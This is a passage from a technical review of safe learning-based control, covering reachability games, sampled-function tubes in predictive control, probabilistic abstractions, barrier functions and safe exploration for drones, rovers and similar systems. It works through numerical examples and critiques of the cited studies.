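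The team tested the framework on real quadrotors that moved vertically between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. The model had only two state variables, altitude and vertical speed. In one experiment, the vehicle began learning in mid-air with an untrained controller. In another, it started with a cautious bound and recomputed that bound from flight data, so the safe set grew. A fan caused the disturbance in the retreat described earlier, and the vehicle had never flown in its airflow before. Without the live check, the fan could drive the vehicle into the ground even while the safety controller was active. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the method, notes that the vehicle learned to fly without crashing even though the safety analysis treated it as a point mass.

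These flights are stronger evidence than a simulated pendulum, but they took place indoors. The framework is weaker outdoors because it assumes that the disturbance is a fixed function of the state, so the Gaussian process treats gusts as measurement noise and averages them out. With enough data, the opponent's range would shrink toward the average force and no longer include forces as strong as a real gust. Engineers would have to add the gust limit to the range themselves.

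Once model error and noise both have bounds, the game no longer separates them, because the opponent chooses a single total push and may change it at any moment. This can be too cautious if the engineers know that the model error is constant. For example, a constant sideways force only shifts the position around which a hanging pendulum swings, but the opponent may push in whichever direction the pendulum is moving, which makes the swing grow.

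### How much of the true safe set the game recovers

In simulation, researchers can compute the true safe set and measure how much of it a method finds. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for a version of the game that needs no initial physical model. Its Gaussian process learns all of f, and it offers two ways to choose β. The larger value covers every state and command in the domain, while the smaller covers only the grid points that the computation uses.

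They drew a system with two state variables at random from their own Gaussian process and measured it at 100 points without noise. The table shows what percentage of the true safe set each choice recovered.

| Confidence | β, whole domain | Recovered | β, grid only | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.48 | 69.8 | 4.26 | 78.8 |
| 90% | 6.45 | 63.0 | 4.73 | 74.6 |
| 99% | 7.33 | 54.5 | 5.32 | 70.9 |
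| 99.9% | 8.02 | 48.7 | 5.63 | 68.3 |

An older method that uses a single limit on how fast f can change recovered 51.3 per cent, more than the whole-domain version did at 99.9 per cent confidence. The older method had the advantage of a limit calculated from the true system. The whole-domain β is also larger than it needs to be. When Oh and colleagues set it for 50 per cent confidence, it covered 99.7 per cent of the functions they drew to test it.

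Another test used 50 measurements of a random polynomial system, which the Gaussian process did not match exactly. The older method recovered 11.4 per cent of the true safe set, while the new one recovered 92.4 per cent with a smooth kernel and 57.0 per cent with a rougher one. All the computed sets lay inside the true one. But the team calculated β from a random 10,000 of the 100 million combinations of state and command on the grid, so strictly speaking, even the grid guarantee did not apply.

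The guarantee also assumes that the true system is a random draw from the Gaussian process, which is stronger than assuming that its complexity is at most B. With noisy data, the recovered shares would probably be lower.

Solving the game numerically adds its own error. Vertovec, Ober-Blöbaum and Margellos (2022), in *Verification of safety critical control policies using kernel methods*, point out that the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the numerical solution. They model the error in V with another Gaussian process and use their confidence in the result to decide when the safety controller should take over.

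### Plans that end in a safe set

*Predictive control* doesn't compute the whole safe region in advance. At every step, it looks for a plan that is safe from the present state:

1. Measure the state.
2. Choose commands for a fixed number of future steps, called the horizon.
3. Predict the *tube*, which is the sequence of reachable sets under those commands, allowing for model error and noise.
4. Accept the plan only if the tube stays inside the limits and ends inside a *terminal set*.
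5. Apply the first command and start again.

The terminal set is an invariant set in which a simple backup controller is known to be safe, such as a set of states close to hovering. Without it, a plan can lead to a crash just beyond its horizon. A drone flying at 10 m/s with a half-second horizon plans only 5 metres ahead, so it would continue at full speed when it is 8 metres from a wall. If every plan must end near hovering, the plan has to include a stop, so the drone brakes in time.

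The terminal set also ensures that the planner never runs out of safe plans. At the next step, the controller can use the rest of the old plan and add one step of the backup controller. This property, *recursive feasibility*, holds only if the new tube fits wherever the old one did, and ensuring this takes care when the model is uncertain.

A *predictive safety filter* uses the same test. It counts a learned controller's command as safe if it can find a safe plan that begins with that command.

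The plan should allow for later corrections. In the example system, suppose the force is at most 0.2 and the noise at most 0.1. If the planner fixes all its commands in advance, the tube extends 0.3 on either side of its centre after one step, 0.66 after two and 7.8 after ten. But a controller that measures the state at every step can keep the state within 1.0 of zero indefinitely. Planners therefore often include a simple feedback rule in their predictions, which brings the possible paths closer together.

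### Why a fresh model error at every step inflates the tube

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) combines a terminal set with a tube based on Gaussian process error bounds. The tube is a chain of ellipsoids, each covering every state the system could reach from the previous one under the worst model error at that step.

They do not assume that the errors at different steps are independent, so the tube is valid however the errors are related. But it makes no use of the relation either. The worst error may point one way at one step and the opposite way at the next, although the true f is a single function and could never behave like that. A simple system shows the cost:

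next x = −x + d

Suppose the state starts at zero and d is constant, with a magnitude of at most 0.1. The state then alternates between d and zero, so it never gets further than 0.1 from zero. If d can change at every step within the same bounds, alternating it between 0.1 and −0.1 moves the state to 0.1, then −0.2, then 0.3. The state can be 1.0 from zero after ten steps and 10 from zero after 100.

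The predicted spread for the hovering drone was instead too narrow. A worst-case tube stays safe but can become too wide to fit inside the limits.

### Sampling whole functions

Prajapat and colleagues avoid this with the randomly drawn functions described in the previous section, at least one of which lies within a tolerance ε of the true f, with the chosen confidence. They simulate each function over the whole horizon without changing it, so its error stays consistent from step to step. They then surround each simulated path with a ball that covers the remaining error and the noise. After k steps its radius is

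(ε + noise limit) × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

where L limits how fast two nearby states can move apart in one step. (The formula leaves out a constant that converts errors in f into changes in the state.) The tube is the union of all the balls.

In the system above, if we space eleven values of d 0.02 apart from −0.1 to 0.1, at least one is within 0.01 of the true value. If the noise is also at most 0.01, the balls grow by 0.02 per step, because L is 1. Over ten steps, the tube stays within 0.28 of zero. Assuming that the model error can change at every step raises this bound to 1.1.

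This method treats model error and noise separately, except for the small leftover ε. Within the balls, it still assumes the worst noise at every step. This is correct for a guarantee against all permitted noise, but it does not account for how unlikely a sequence of worst-case noise is. Prajapat and colleagues leave a less cautious treatment of the noise to future work.

The method also has to restore recursive feasibility, because the tube from a new state need not fit inside the old one. After each real step, the controller predicts each function's path again and compares it with the old prediction. It discards any function whose path has moved further than the noise and the tolerance ε allow. This test never discards a function within ε of the truth, and the old plan remains safe for every remaining function. If a safe plan exists at the start, then with probability at least 1 − δ one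 exists at every later step and the system never breaks its limits.

### What the sampled tube costs

The number of functions rises steeply as the tolerance ε shrinks. For the Matérn kernels, a common family, the upper limit on this number grows like e^(C(1/ε)^(q/ν)), where C is a constant, q is the number of inputs to the unknown function and ν describes how smooth it is. If q and ν are both 2, halving the tolerance squares the limit, so 100 functions become 10,000. With four inputs and the same ν, halving it raises the limit to the fourth power, so 100 functions become 100 million. The limit grows more slowly for the smoother kernel used in earlier examples.

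The main test was a simulated car changing lanes to avoid an obstacle. The car had four state variables, and the unknown part of its motion depended on its heading and steering angle. The Gaussian process learned from 45 noise-free measurements. Prajapat and colleagues computed tubes for a fixed sequence of commands with 200, 20,000 and 20 million sampled functions, at 99 per cent confidence. The tube narrowed as the number of functions grew, and with enough of them it stayed inside the track for all 51 steps, or about three seconds. The ellipsoids of Koller and colleagues grew exponentially. They were extremely wide after 14 steps and became too large to compute over longer horizons.

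The car needed so many functions partly because its model had three unknown components, and a sample counts only if all three are close to the truth. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of being close, the chance that all three are close is 1 in a million. The noise was tiny, at most one millionth in the model's units, so the test mainly shows that the method handles model error well and provides little evidence about strong gusts.

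In another simulation, the controller brought a pendulum upright and kept it within a speed limit. It needed only 70 functions for 99.9 per cent confidence, because the pendulum had a single unknown component. One round of planning took about 105 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, about seven times the pendulum's 15-millisecond time step, so the controller was too slow to run on a real pendulum with that time step. The demonstration is less rigorous than the theorem, because the team estimated by simulation how likely a sample is to be close to the truth and designed the terminal set using 100 sampled functions.

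In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) present a related method that also updates the model during operation. Every plan must stay within the limits and return to an invariant safe set, for every f inside the error bound and every permitted sequence of noise. Each f stays fixed along the plan while the noise varies. The system only has to be able to return, so a drone can keep flying as long as a safe way back exists. They demonstrate the method on car racing and on a drone flying under aerodynamic effects. The guarantee of finding safe manoeuvres covers only those that leave a margin proportional to the largest possible noise.

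### How the methods compare

| | Lyapunov | Hamilton-Jacobi | Predictive control with sampled functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What engineers compute | One level set | The largest safe set for the bound | A safe plan from the present state |
| State variables in the tests above | 2 | 2 | 2 and 4 |
| When most computing happens | Beforehand | Beforehand, then seconds or minutes per update | At every step, about 0.1 seconds for a pendulum |
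| Main source of caution | Shape of v, grid margin | Disturbance may change at every moment | Leftover error, worst-case noise, limited horizon |
| Noise in the motion | Assumed absent | Assumed absent | Bounded, separate from model error |

The number of state variables matters most for the two methods that use a grid. Oh and colleagues used 41 grid points per variable, or 1,681 states for two variables. With the same number of points per variable, four variables would require 2.8 million states and six would require 4.75 billion. A full model of a drone typically has twelve variables. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* acknowledges this problem and points to techniques that split a large system into loosely connected parts. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest a grid that is finer only where necessary.

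Predictive control needs no grid over the whole state space, so it is probably the most promising of the three methods for larger systems. But it gives engineers no map of the safe operating domain, which consists of all the states from which the planner can find a safe plan. They can check whether a state belongs to the domain only by running the planner from that state. They also still need a terminal set, often built from a Lyapunov function near the target. For a slow system with few variables, the game seems the better choice because it finds the largest safe set and leaves almost nothing to compute during operation.

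To account for gusts, each of these methods needs a firm limit on their strength, so a rare gust can determine the size of the whole region. Suppose the engineers of the example system know the force d exactly and almost every gust is below 0.1, but one in a million reaches 0.4. They would have to certify the system as if any gust could reach 0.4. The certified region would extend only 0.5 on either side of zero, instead of the 2.0 that a limit of 0.1 would allow.

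## How is a failure probability certified when the noise has no useful bound?

When the noise has no useful bound, engineers can't guarantee that the system will never leave its limits, so they certify that the chance of failure within a stated time is below some figure. To calculate that figure, they can divide the states into regions and bound the probability of every move between them, or they can look for a *barrier function*, whose average value limits the chance of failure. The region method can get as close to the true probability as engineers like, but it runs out of memory beyond a few state variables.

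### Why the certificate needs a time limit

Gusts that follow a bell curve have no upper limit, so no bounded set of states is invariant. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, point out that the probability of staying safe forever is then zero. Risk accumulates with each step, so a failure chance of 0.0001 per step becomes about 63 per cent over 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes for a controller that acts ten times a second. Keeping the risk of a one-hour flight below 1 per cent requires a failure chance of at most about 1 in 3.6 million per step.

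The simplest approach is to assume a limit on the noise and add the probability of exceeding it to the failure probability. In the previous section's example, only one gust in a million exceeded 0.1. Engineers can certify the system as if 0.1 were the limit, then add the chance, at most 1 per cent, that a larger gust arrives within 10,000 steps. This works with every method that needs bounded noise.

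It works less well for a bell curve. Take the example system from the earlier sections,

next x = 1.2x + u + d + w

with noise w that has a standard deviation of 0.1. For the same 1 per cent over 10,000 steps, the cap has to be 0.49. That is above 0.42, the largest noise for which this system has any invariant interval. The trouble is that a capped certificate has to survive a gust of 0.49 at every step, always in the same direction, which practically never happens.

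### Working backwards from the last step

*Dynamic programming* calculates the exact failure probability by working backwards from the final step. Laurenti and Lahijanian use a simple system in which the next x is the present x plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the limits are at −1 and 1. With one step to go, the chance of leaving is 16 per cent at x = 0.9 and 2 per cent at x = 0.8. With two steps to go, the failure probability at any x is the average of these one-step figures over all the places the noise might take x, and each further step back repeats the averaging.

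If there is a controller, it applies the command with the lowest average at each state. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that such a controller, which uses only the present state and the number of steps left, does as well as any that also uses the history or chooses commands at random.

No computer can carry out this calculation for infinitely many states, so engineers need an approximation that never underestimates the failure probability. Regions and barriers both provide one.

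### Turning a drone into a table of probabilities

Badings and colleagues use regions for systems with linear equations, noise of unknown distribution and parameters known only within a range. They turn the system into an *interval Markov decision process*, a model with finitely many states and actions in which each move has a range of possible probabilities instead of a single one. For the drone with the unweighed parcel, the procedure is as follows:

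1. Divide the safe positions and speeds into regions, and treat everything outside as one extra region that the drone never leaves.
2. Define actions. Each action steers the drone to a small target, and is available in a region only if some permitted thrust would reach the target from every state there, assuming the nominal mass.
3. Work out how far the drone could land from the target if its mass isn't the nominal one.
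4. Add a recorded gust to that range of landing points, which gives a box of possible next states. Repeat this for every recorded gust.
5. For each region, count the boxes that lie entirely inside it and the boxes that at least touch it. These counts give a lower and an upper limit on the probability of landing there.
6. Work backwards from the last step, choosing the best action in each region under the worst probabilities the ranges allow.

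Consider only the drone's speed, in the earlier case where one step at full thrust in still air brings it to between 9.82 and 10.04 m/s, depending on the mass. A gust of −0.05 moves this range to between 9.77 and 9.99, entirely within the limit of 10. A gust of 0.2 moves it entirely outside. With no gust the range straddles the limit, so the sample counts towards the upper probability of failure but not the lower one. (The boxes in the paper are wider, because they cover every speed in the region and every permitted thrust.)

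The method therefore treats the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Not knowing the parcel's mass widens the boxes and increases the gap between the two counts. Weighing the parcel narrows that gap. The gusts scatter the boxes over several regions.

To illustrate the worst case in step 6, suppose an action leads to a calm region with probability 0.75 to 0.90, to a risky region with probability 0.05 to 0.20, and to failure with probability 0 to 0.05. The later risk of failure is 1 per cent from the calm region and 10 per cent from the risky one. The worst case assigns the maximum of 0.05 to failure, then the maximum of 0.20 to the risky region, and the remaining 0.75 to the calm region. The total risk is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.0075, or about 7.8 per cent. In the most favourable case, it would be 1.9 per cent.

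The worst-case mass may differ from step to step, as in the game against the worst disturbance, even though the true mass is constant. This makes the certificate more cautious than it needs to be.

### What confidence costs

The counts come from a limited number of recorded gusts, so each probability needs a statistical margin. With N samples, the upper limit is

share of boxes that touch the region + √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

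where β is the chance that this limit is wrong. With L regions and M actions there are up to LM ranges, each with two ends, so the whole table is right with confidence 1 − 2βLM.

In the drone test, Badings and colleagues used 24 × 20 = 480 regions and 20,000 samples. If there are as many actions as regions, an overall confidence of 99 per cent requires a β of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, which gives a margin of 0.021. Raising the confidence to 99.9999 per cent raises the margin only to 0.026. Halving the margin at the same confidence takes four times as many samples.

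Ruling out rarer failures takes more samples. The lower limits use a different formula, and if all N = 20,000 boxes land inside one safe region, the probability of landing there is at least (β/N)^(1/N), or 0.9986. The failure probability could therefore be up to 0.0014 per step, even though no sample failed. Over 12 steps the risk reaches 1.6 per cent, which may be acceptable, but over 10,000 steps the certificate is worthless. Reducing the per-step bound to 0.0001 would take about 300,000 samples and still allow a 63 per cent risk of failure over 10,000 steps.

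### Tests on a drone, a building and a patient

In the drone test, the mass had the same range as before, with a nominal value of 1 kg. The drone had to reach a position of at least 8 within 12 steps while keeping its speed below 10. For each starting state, Badings and colleagues calculated a guaranteed minimum probability of success, then simulated the drone to check whether the true probability was at least that high. The guarantee held for every starting state, even when the mass was well outside the range. For a version that assumed the nominal mass, the guarantee failed in 6 per cent of starting states when the true mass was at the edge of the range.

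The team set the noise almost to zero in this test, which isolates the effect of the unknown mass but provides little evidence about how well the method works in strong gusts. Passing the test also shows only that the guarantee was true, and a guarantee of at least 60 per cent is true if the drone succeeds 70 per cent of the time.

A second test included noise. A controller had to keep five rooms between 18.5 and 23.5 °C for five hours, in 15 steps of 20 minutes, with radiators of uncertain power. (The main text gives the uncertainty as 10 per cent either way, and the appendix as 20.) Each room has two state variables, its own temperature and its radiator's, so the building has ten. A state space with ten variables is far too large to divide into regions. Even for two rooms, the coarsest grid had about 140,000 regions and exhausted the memory of a computer with 64 gigabytes.

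Badings and colleagues therefore handled each room separately and treated heat from its neighbours as another unknown, limited by the largest temperature difference allowed between rooms, 5 °C. The computation then grows in proportion to the number of rooms. But each room's guarantee holds only while the others stay within their limits, so the risks add up. If each room has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the guarantee for all five is 95 per cent.

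A finer grid gave better guarantees but took longer. The calculation took under 6 seconds with 15 × 25 regions per room and 8 minutes with 70 × 100. On the finest grid, allowing for uncertainty about the radiators raised the number of possible moves from 52 million to 82 million and the calculation time from 5 minutes to 8.

They also applied the method to a standard model of anaesthesia, which tracks a drug's concentration in three compartments of the body. Several parameters differ between patients, so they allowed these to vary by 10 per cent. This uncertainty is epistemic, because the parameters are fixed for any one patient. The method found a safe dosing rule for most starting concentrations, but not when the concentration in the third compartment started above about 8.

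### When the equation is unknown too

The method of Badings and colleagues requires an equation with a few uncertain parameters. The method in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) requires only recorded transitions and a Lipschitz constant L for the system's motion.

Suppose a gust took the drone from one state in a region to a recorded next state. Nobody measured the gust, but the same gust would have taken the drone from any other state in the region to a point whose distance from the recorded next state is at most L times the distance between the two starting states. The method adds a similar term if the recorded command differs from the planned one. The resulting bound gives a box around the recorded next state, and the engineers count boxes as before. The argument doesn't require the noise to be added to the motion, so it also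 covers gusts that push harder at high speed.

Choosing the region size now involves a trade-off, because large regions make large boxes, while small regions each contain few recorded transitions, which widens the statistical margins. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that the boxes can also become so large that they reach regions where no recorded transition ended, so the table includes moves that may be impossible. For a known linear system, by contrast, enough samples can determine whether each move is possible.

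### Barrier functions

A *stochastic barrier function* B needs no regions. It is zero or more everywhere and at least 1 in every state outside the limits. Suppose that from any state within the limits, the average value of B at the next step is at most c higher than its present value. Then

chance of failure within T steps ≤ B(starting state) + cT

This follows from averaging B over many runs, each frozen at the moment it leaves the limits. After T steps, the average is at most B's starting value plus cT. B is at least 1 for every failed run and never negative, so the share of failed runs can't exceed this average.

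If engineers have only a model of f with an error bound, the condition on c must hold for every f within that bound. The result then holds with the confidence level of the error bound, which is the usual nested guarantee. If B changes by at most L_B per unit of distance, a model error of at most e can add up to L_B × e to the rise in B at each step. Calculating the rise directly often gives a much tighter bound.

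For the example system, put the limits at −1 and 1, and let the controller apply u = −1.2x until it reaches its full force of 0.5. Near zero, this cancels the system's own motion, and the next state is just d + w. Try B = x², x⁴ and x⁸, which all equal 1 at the limits. In each case the average of B rises most when x is zero. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, these are the bounds on the chance of failure within 100 steps, starting from zero:

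| Largest possible force e | B = x² | B = x⁴ | B = x⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | no guarantee | 43% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | no guarantee | 10% | 0.076% |
| 0 (d known) | no guarantee | 3% | 0.011% |

The choice of barrier matters a great deal. The chance of failure is the same in every column, but the barrier x² is already large well inside the limits, so ordinary gusts quickly raise its average.

More data could tighten the bound on the force. With x⁸, halving that bound lowers the bound on the failure probability more than ninefold. The failure bound in the last row is due to noise alone, so measuring the force can't improve it. With the force known, x⁸ also gives a bound of about 1 per cent over 10,000 steps, a case where capping the noise gave no invariant interval.

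### How close the bounds come to the truth

Laurenti and Lahijanian compared barriers and regions on their simple system, starting within 0.25 of zero and running for ten steps. These are the certified probabilities of staying within the limits:

| Method | Certified, per cent |
|---|---|
| Barrier, polynomial of degree 4 | 82.75 |
| Barrier, polynomial of degree 16 | 83.86 |
| Barrier, neural network | 80.2 |
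| Regions 0.1 wide | 75.1 |
| Regions 0.02 wide | 97.5 |
| True probability | 98.84 |

The bounds from barriers stop improving well before they reach the true probability, because c has to cover the largest rise at any state and the bound adds that rise at every step, wherever the system is. The region-based method doesn't have this limit, because Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that as the regions shrink, its result converges to the true probability and its controller converges to the best one.

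(Their search among polynomials of degree 2 certified only 0.1 per cent. But x² itself has an average rise of 0.01 per step, which gives 1 − 0.0625 − 0.1, or 83.75 per cent. The search apparently missed it, so a poor result from a numerical search doesn't prove that no good barrier exists.)

Because both methods approximate the same dynamic programme, engineers can combine them. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) uses that programme to derive barriers for a fixed number of steps, for staying safe and for reaching a goal while avoiding danger. For nonlinear systems, Laurenti and Lahijanian recommend barriers whose values can jump from one region to the next. A barrier that is constant within each region and free to change at every step amounts to the region method. Engineers could therefore start with a smooth barrier and divide the state space only where the barrier's bound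 is too loose.

### Limits on probability and limits on the worst cases

For linear systems, engineers can often impose the probability directly on the next state. A *chance constraint* requires a limit to hold with probability at least 1 − ε. It is equivalent to a stricter limit on the prediction:

predicted value ≤ limit − k × standard deviation of the noise

If gusts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, a 1 per cent risk gives a k of 2.33, so the drone's predicted speed must stay below 9.77 m/s. Modares uses k = √((1 − ε)/ε), which is 9.95 for the same risk and lowers the limit to 9.0 m/s. This k is valid for any noise with that standard deviation, so it is very cautious if the noise follows a bell curve.

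Modares looks for a controller that puts the next state in a slightly shrunken copy of the safe set with probability 1 − ε. His proof multiplies this probability over successive steps, so if ε is 1 per cent, the guaranteed probability of staying safe falls to 37 per cent after 100 steps. He acknowledges that the risk can become unacceptable over long periods.

When the size of the noise is unknown, the method estimates it from samples and adds a margin that holds with a chosen confidence. The formula for this margin includes the largest value the noise can take, which is infinite for truly Gaussian noise, so the guarantee strictly requires bounded noise.

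A chance constraint also does not account for how far the limit is exceeded. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) does, because it is the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5 per cent. Suppose that in 100 simulated steps the five highest speeds are 9.7, 9.8, 9.9, 10.1 and 10.3 m/s. Their average is 9.96, so the drone meets a CVaR limit of 10. If the highest speed were 12 instead of 10.3, the average would be 10.3 and the drone would fail, although it would exceed 10 m/s just as often. A CVaR limit is always at least as strict as the matching chance constraint, and engineers can estimate CVaR from noise samples without knowing the distribution. But the estimate depends on the few worst samples, and Modares leaves the estimate's confidence level to other work. CVaR seems most useful where a large violation is much worse than a small one, as with room temperature, and less useful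 where the violation is a collision with a wall.

Modares designs the controller directly from data, without identifying the equation. His example has four state variables and three inputs, so identifying the equation would take at least seven independent measurements, and he uses five. But the main theorem assumes that engineers can measure the noise while they collect the data, in which case they could subtract it and have no model error left to bound. Without those measurements, his alternative treats the noise as zero during learning and limits how strongly it can distort the result, which is a weaker basis for a certificate. The simulation adds little support because it shows no violation in 100 runs, which is hard to reconcile with noise of standard deviation 0.32 and a limit only 0.1 from zero.

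### How the cost grows with the number of variables

The methods for bounded noise that use a grid store one value for each grid point. A table of probabilities needs an entry for every pair of regions, so its size grows with the square of their number. Nazeri and colleagues reduce it by storing the probabilities for each state variable separately, for example one table for the next position and another for the next speed. With 20 intervals per variable, the tables for a single action contain this many numbers:

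| State variables | Regions | One joint table | Separate tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 320,000 | 32,000 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 51 billion | 26 million |
| 6 | 64 million | 8 million billion | 15 billion |

In tests that included a pendulum and a robot with four state variables, the separate tables took up to 23 times less memory than a leading joint method. With the same data, they also raised the certified probability by up to 25 percentage points. The probability rises because fewer probabilities share the allowance for error, and because a box no longer has to fit inside a region in every direction at once to count towards a lower limit.

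The method assumes that the noise in each variable is independent of the noise in the others. A gust that speeds up a drone also shifts its position within the same step, so the assumption fails for the drone as it stands. Nazeri and colleagues note that a change of variables can sometimes make the noise independent. Even then, six variables would need more than 100 gigabytes per action, and a full drone model has twelve.

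Barriers avoid the table, but they also become harder to find as the number of variables grows. A polynomial of degree 8 has 45 terms with two variables and 125,970 with twelve. Engineers can train a neural network as a barrier instead, but Laurenti and Lahijanian note that the effort needed to prove it valid grows exponentially with the number of variables.

For systems with up to about four variables, using regions seems better when the failure probability has to be accurate. For a full drone model, capping the noise and using predictive control is probably more practical, provided the motors are strong enough to withstand a gust as strong as the cap at every step. Engineers then have to add the chance of a stronger gust to the failure probability, and they have to estimate that chance from the most extreme gusts, for which they have the fewest records.

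## How is the certified domain expanded, and where does growth stop?

Engineers enlarge the certified domain by collecting data near its edge, where measurements reveal most about the states just outside. The new data tighten the error bound, so a new certificate covers more states, and they repeat the process. Several theorems guarantee that this finds nearly every state the system can reach from its starting region through safe steps alone. Those may be far fewer than all the safe states, because unsafe states can separate one safe region from another. Noise and limited motor force also set a maximum size for the domain that more data can't increase, and with many state variables the learning may take too long to get near it.

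### Measuring where it could certify something new

SafeOpt, the algorithm for tuning controllers on real hardware, already contains the basic loop. It can switch directly between any two safe settings, but a robot has to travel through the states in between. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adapts the loop to this constraint in an algorithm called SafeMDP.

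Their example is a rover on Mars. It moves exactly as commanded from one square of a map to the next, but nobody knows the terrain. Each square s has an unknown safety value r(s), which must be at least h. A Gaussian process turns noisy measurements into a lower limit l(s) and an upper limit u(s) on that value, and r can change by at most L per metre. The loop runs as follows:

1. Certify squares. A square at distance D from some square s in the present safe set passes if l(s) − L × D ≥ h.
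2. Keep only the squares that the rover can reach in one step from the safe set, and from which it can return to that set through certified squares.
3. Find the *expanders*, which are safe squares where a favourable measurement could certify something new. For an expander, u(s) − L × D ≥ h for at least one uncertified square.
4. Drive to the expander with the widest gap between u and l, along the shortest safe path, and measure there.
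5. Update the Gaussian process and repeat until no expander has a gap wider than a chosen tolerance ε.

Suppose h is 0, L is 1 per metre, and a safe square has a lower limit of 0.5 and an upper limit of 2.5. The lower limit certifies squares up to 0.5 metres away, but a high measurement could extend that to 2.5 metres. If any uncertified square lies within 2.5 metres, the rover has a reason to visit the safe square and measure it. A square 10 metres inside the edge with the same limits is just as uncertain, but measuring it could not enlarge the domain directly.

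### What the theorem promises

To say how far any explorer could get, Turchetta and colleagues define an *expansion operator*. It describes one round of growth for a rover that knows the safety value of every square in its safe set S to within ε:

R_ε(S) = certifiable squares ∩ reachable squares ∩ returnable squares

- The certifiable squares are S itself and every square at distance D from some s in S for which r(s) − ε − L × D is above h.
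- The reachable squares are S and everything one step away from it.
- The returnable squares are those from which the rover can get back to S, in any number of steps, through certifiable squares.

Applying the operator again and again to the initial safe set gives larger and larger sets, until nothing changes. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never visits an unsafe square and after finitely many measurements

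final set for tolerance ε ⊆ certified set ⊆ final set for tolerance 0

The rover therefore finds everything that a careful explorer could find, except squares that require more precision than ε. But both final sets grow from the same starting squares, so neither includes a safe plateau on the far side of an impassable crater. The theorem still holds if the rover never discovers that plateau.

The number of measurements in the theorem grows slightly faster than 1/ε² because the confidence factor also rises as the tolerance ε shrinks. Halving the tolerance therefore takes more than four times as many measurements.

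Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the researchers set the threshold at 25 degrees to be cautious. The area contained a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. In 525 iterations, the rover explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater.

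The rover was also tested with parts of the algorithm removed or replaced. Without the return requirement, it soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety threshold, it crossed the rim of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. When it measured the most uncertain points in the safe set instead of expanders, it remained safe but explored only a small part of the area.

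In the test, Turchetta and colleagues used a safety margin of √β standard deviations with β fixed at 2, or about 1.4 standard deviations, and aimed for safety in each iteration rather than in all of them together. The theorem instead sets β = 2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ), where t is the number of measurements. With an information gain γ of 10, a δ of 0.01 and 100 measurements, that margin is more than 1,500 standard deviations and would have certified nothing. Newer formulas for Gaussian process bounds give margins of about 5 standard deviations in the constant-force example, so theory and practice are now closer, but B is still hard to know.

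### How far the interval can grow

The example system from the earlier sections shows both the growth and its limit:

next x = 1.2x + u + d(x) + w

The controller's force u is at most 0.5 and the noise w at most 0.1. The force d may now vary with x, and the engineers' best estimate of it is zero everywhere. At the start, the error in this estimate is at most 0.2 for states between −1.0 and 1.0, which is just small enough to certify that interval.

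They then collect data inside the interval until the error there is at most 0.05. They also know that d changes by at most 0.2 per unit of distance, so the error at a state outside the measured region is at most 0.05 plus 0.2 times the distance to it. A new edge r has to satisfy

1.2r − 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.2(r − 1) + 0.1 ≤ r

which gives r ≤ 1.375. The system can now visit states up to 1.375, so the engineers bring the error there down to 0.05 as well, and calculate the edge again.

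| Round | Measured up to | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.375 |
| 2 | 1.375 | 1.563 |
| 3 | 1.563 | 1.656 |
| 4 | 1.656 | 1.703 |
| Many | 1.750 | 1.750 |

Each round expands the domain by half the remaining distance to 1.75. The system's drift and the model error each grow by 0.2 for every unit further out. New data remove the added model error but not the drift.

If d could change faster, the domain would grow more slowly but stop at the same point. For example, if d could change by up to 1.8 per unit of distance instead of 0.2, each round would cover only a tenth of the remaining distance, and getting within 0.01 of the stopping point would take 41 rounds instead of 7.

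To get past 1.75, the engineers have to measure more often at the same states. Reducing the error from 0.05 to 0.02 moves the limit to 1.9, and with unlimited data the limit approaches 2.0. Growth stops there because of the noise, so only a stronger motor or weaker gusts would move the limit further.

### Why the explorer should ignore noise

An explorer that seeks out uncertainty must seek only the epistemic part. Suppose a drone can take measurements in a calm place, where the noise variance is 0.04, or in a windy one, where it is 0.4. The model variance starts at 1 in both places, and they are too far apart for data from one to help with the other.

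A drone that always measures where the *total* variance is highest starts at the windy place, where the total is 1.4. One measurement reduces it to 0.69. The drone then goes to the calm place, where the total is 1.04, and one measurement reduces it to 0.08. From then on, it measures only the windy place, because the total there can never fall below 0.4, which is still higher than the calm place's 0.08.

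A drone that measures where the model variance is highest also spends more time in the wind, because each noisy measurement reduces that variance less. It takes about ten measurements at the windy place for each one at the calm place, which keeps the two model variances roughly equal. Both then shrink towards zero, and the drone can move on to other places.

Deciding when to stop also depends on separating model uncertainty from randomness. SafeMDP stops when the gap between the limits on r is small enough at every expander. Those limits describe uncertainty about r, not the scatter of single measurements. If the gap included the noise, a tolerance below the noise level would keep the rover measuring forever. If a model's bias is mistaken for noise, exploration stops too early.

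### When the motion itself is unknown

In SafeMDP, the rover's dynamics are known, so it has to learn only which places are safe. But a drone that is still learning its own dynamics may miss the state it was meant to measure. The online learning method of Prajapat and colleagues learns from such misses.

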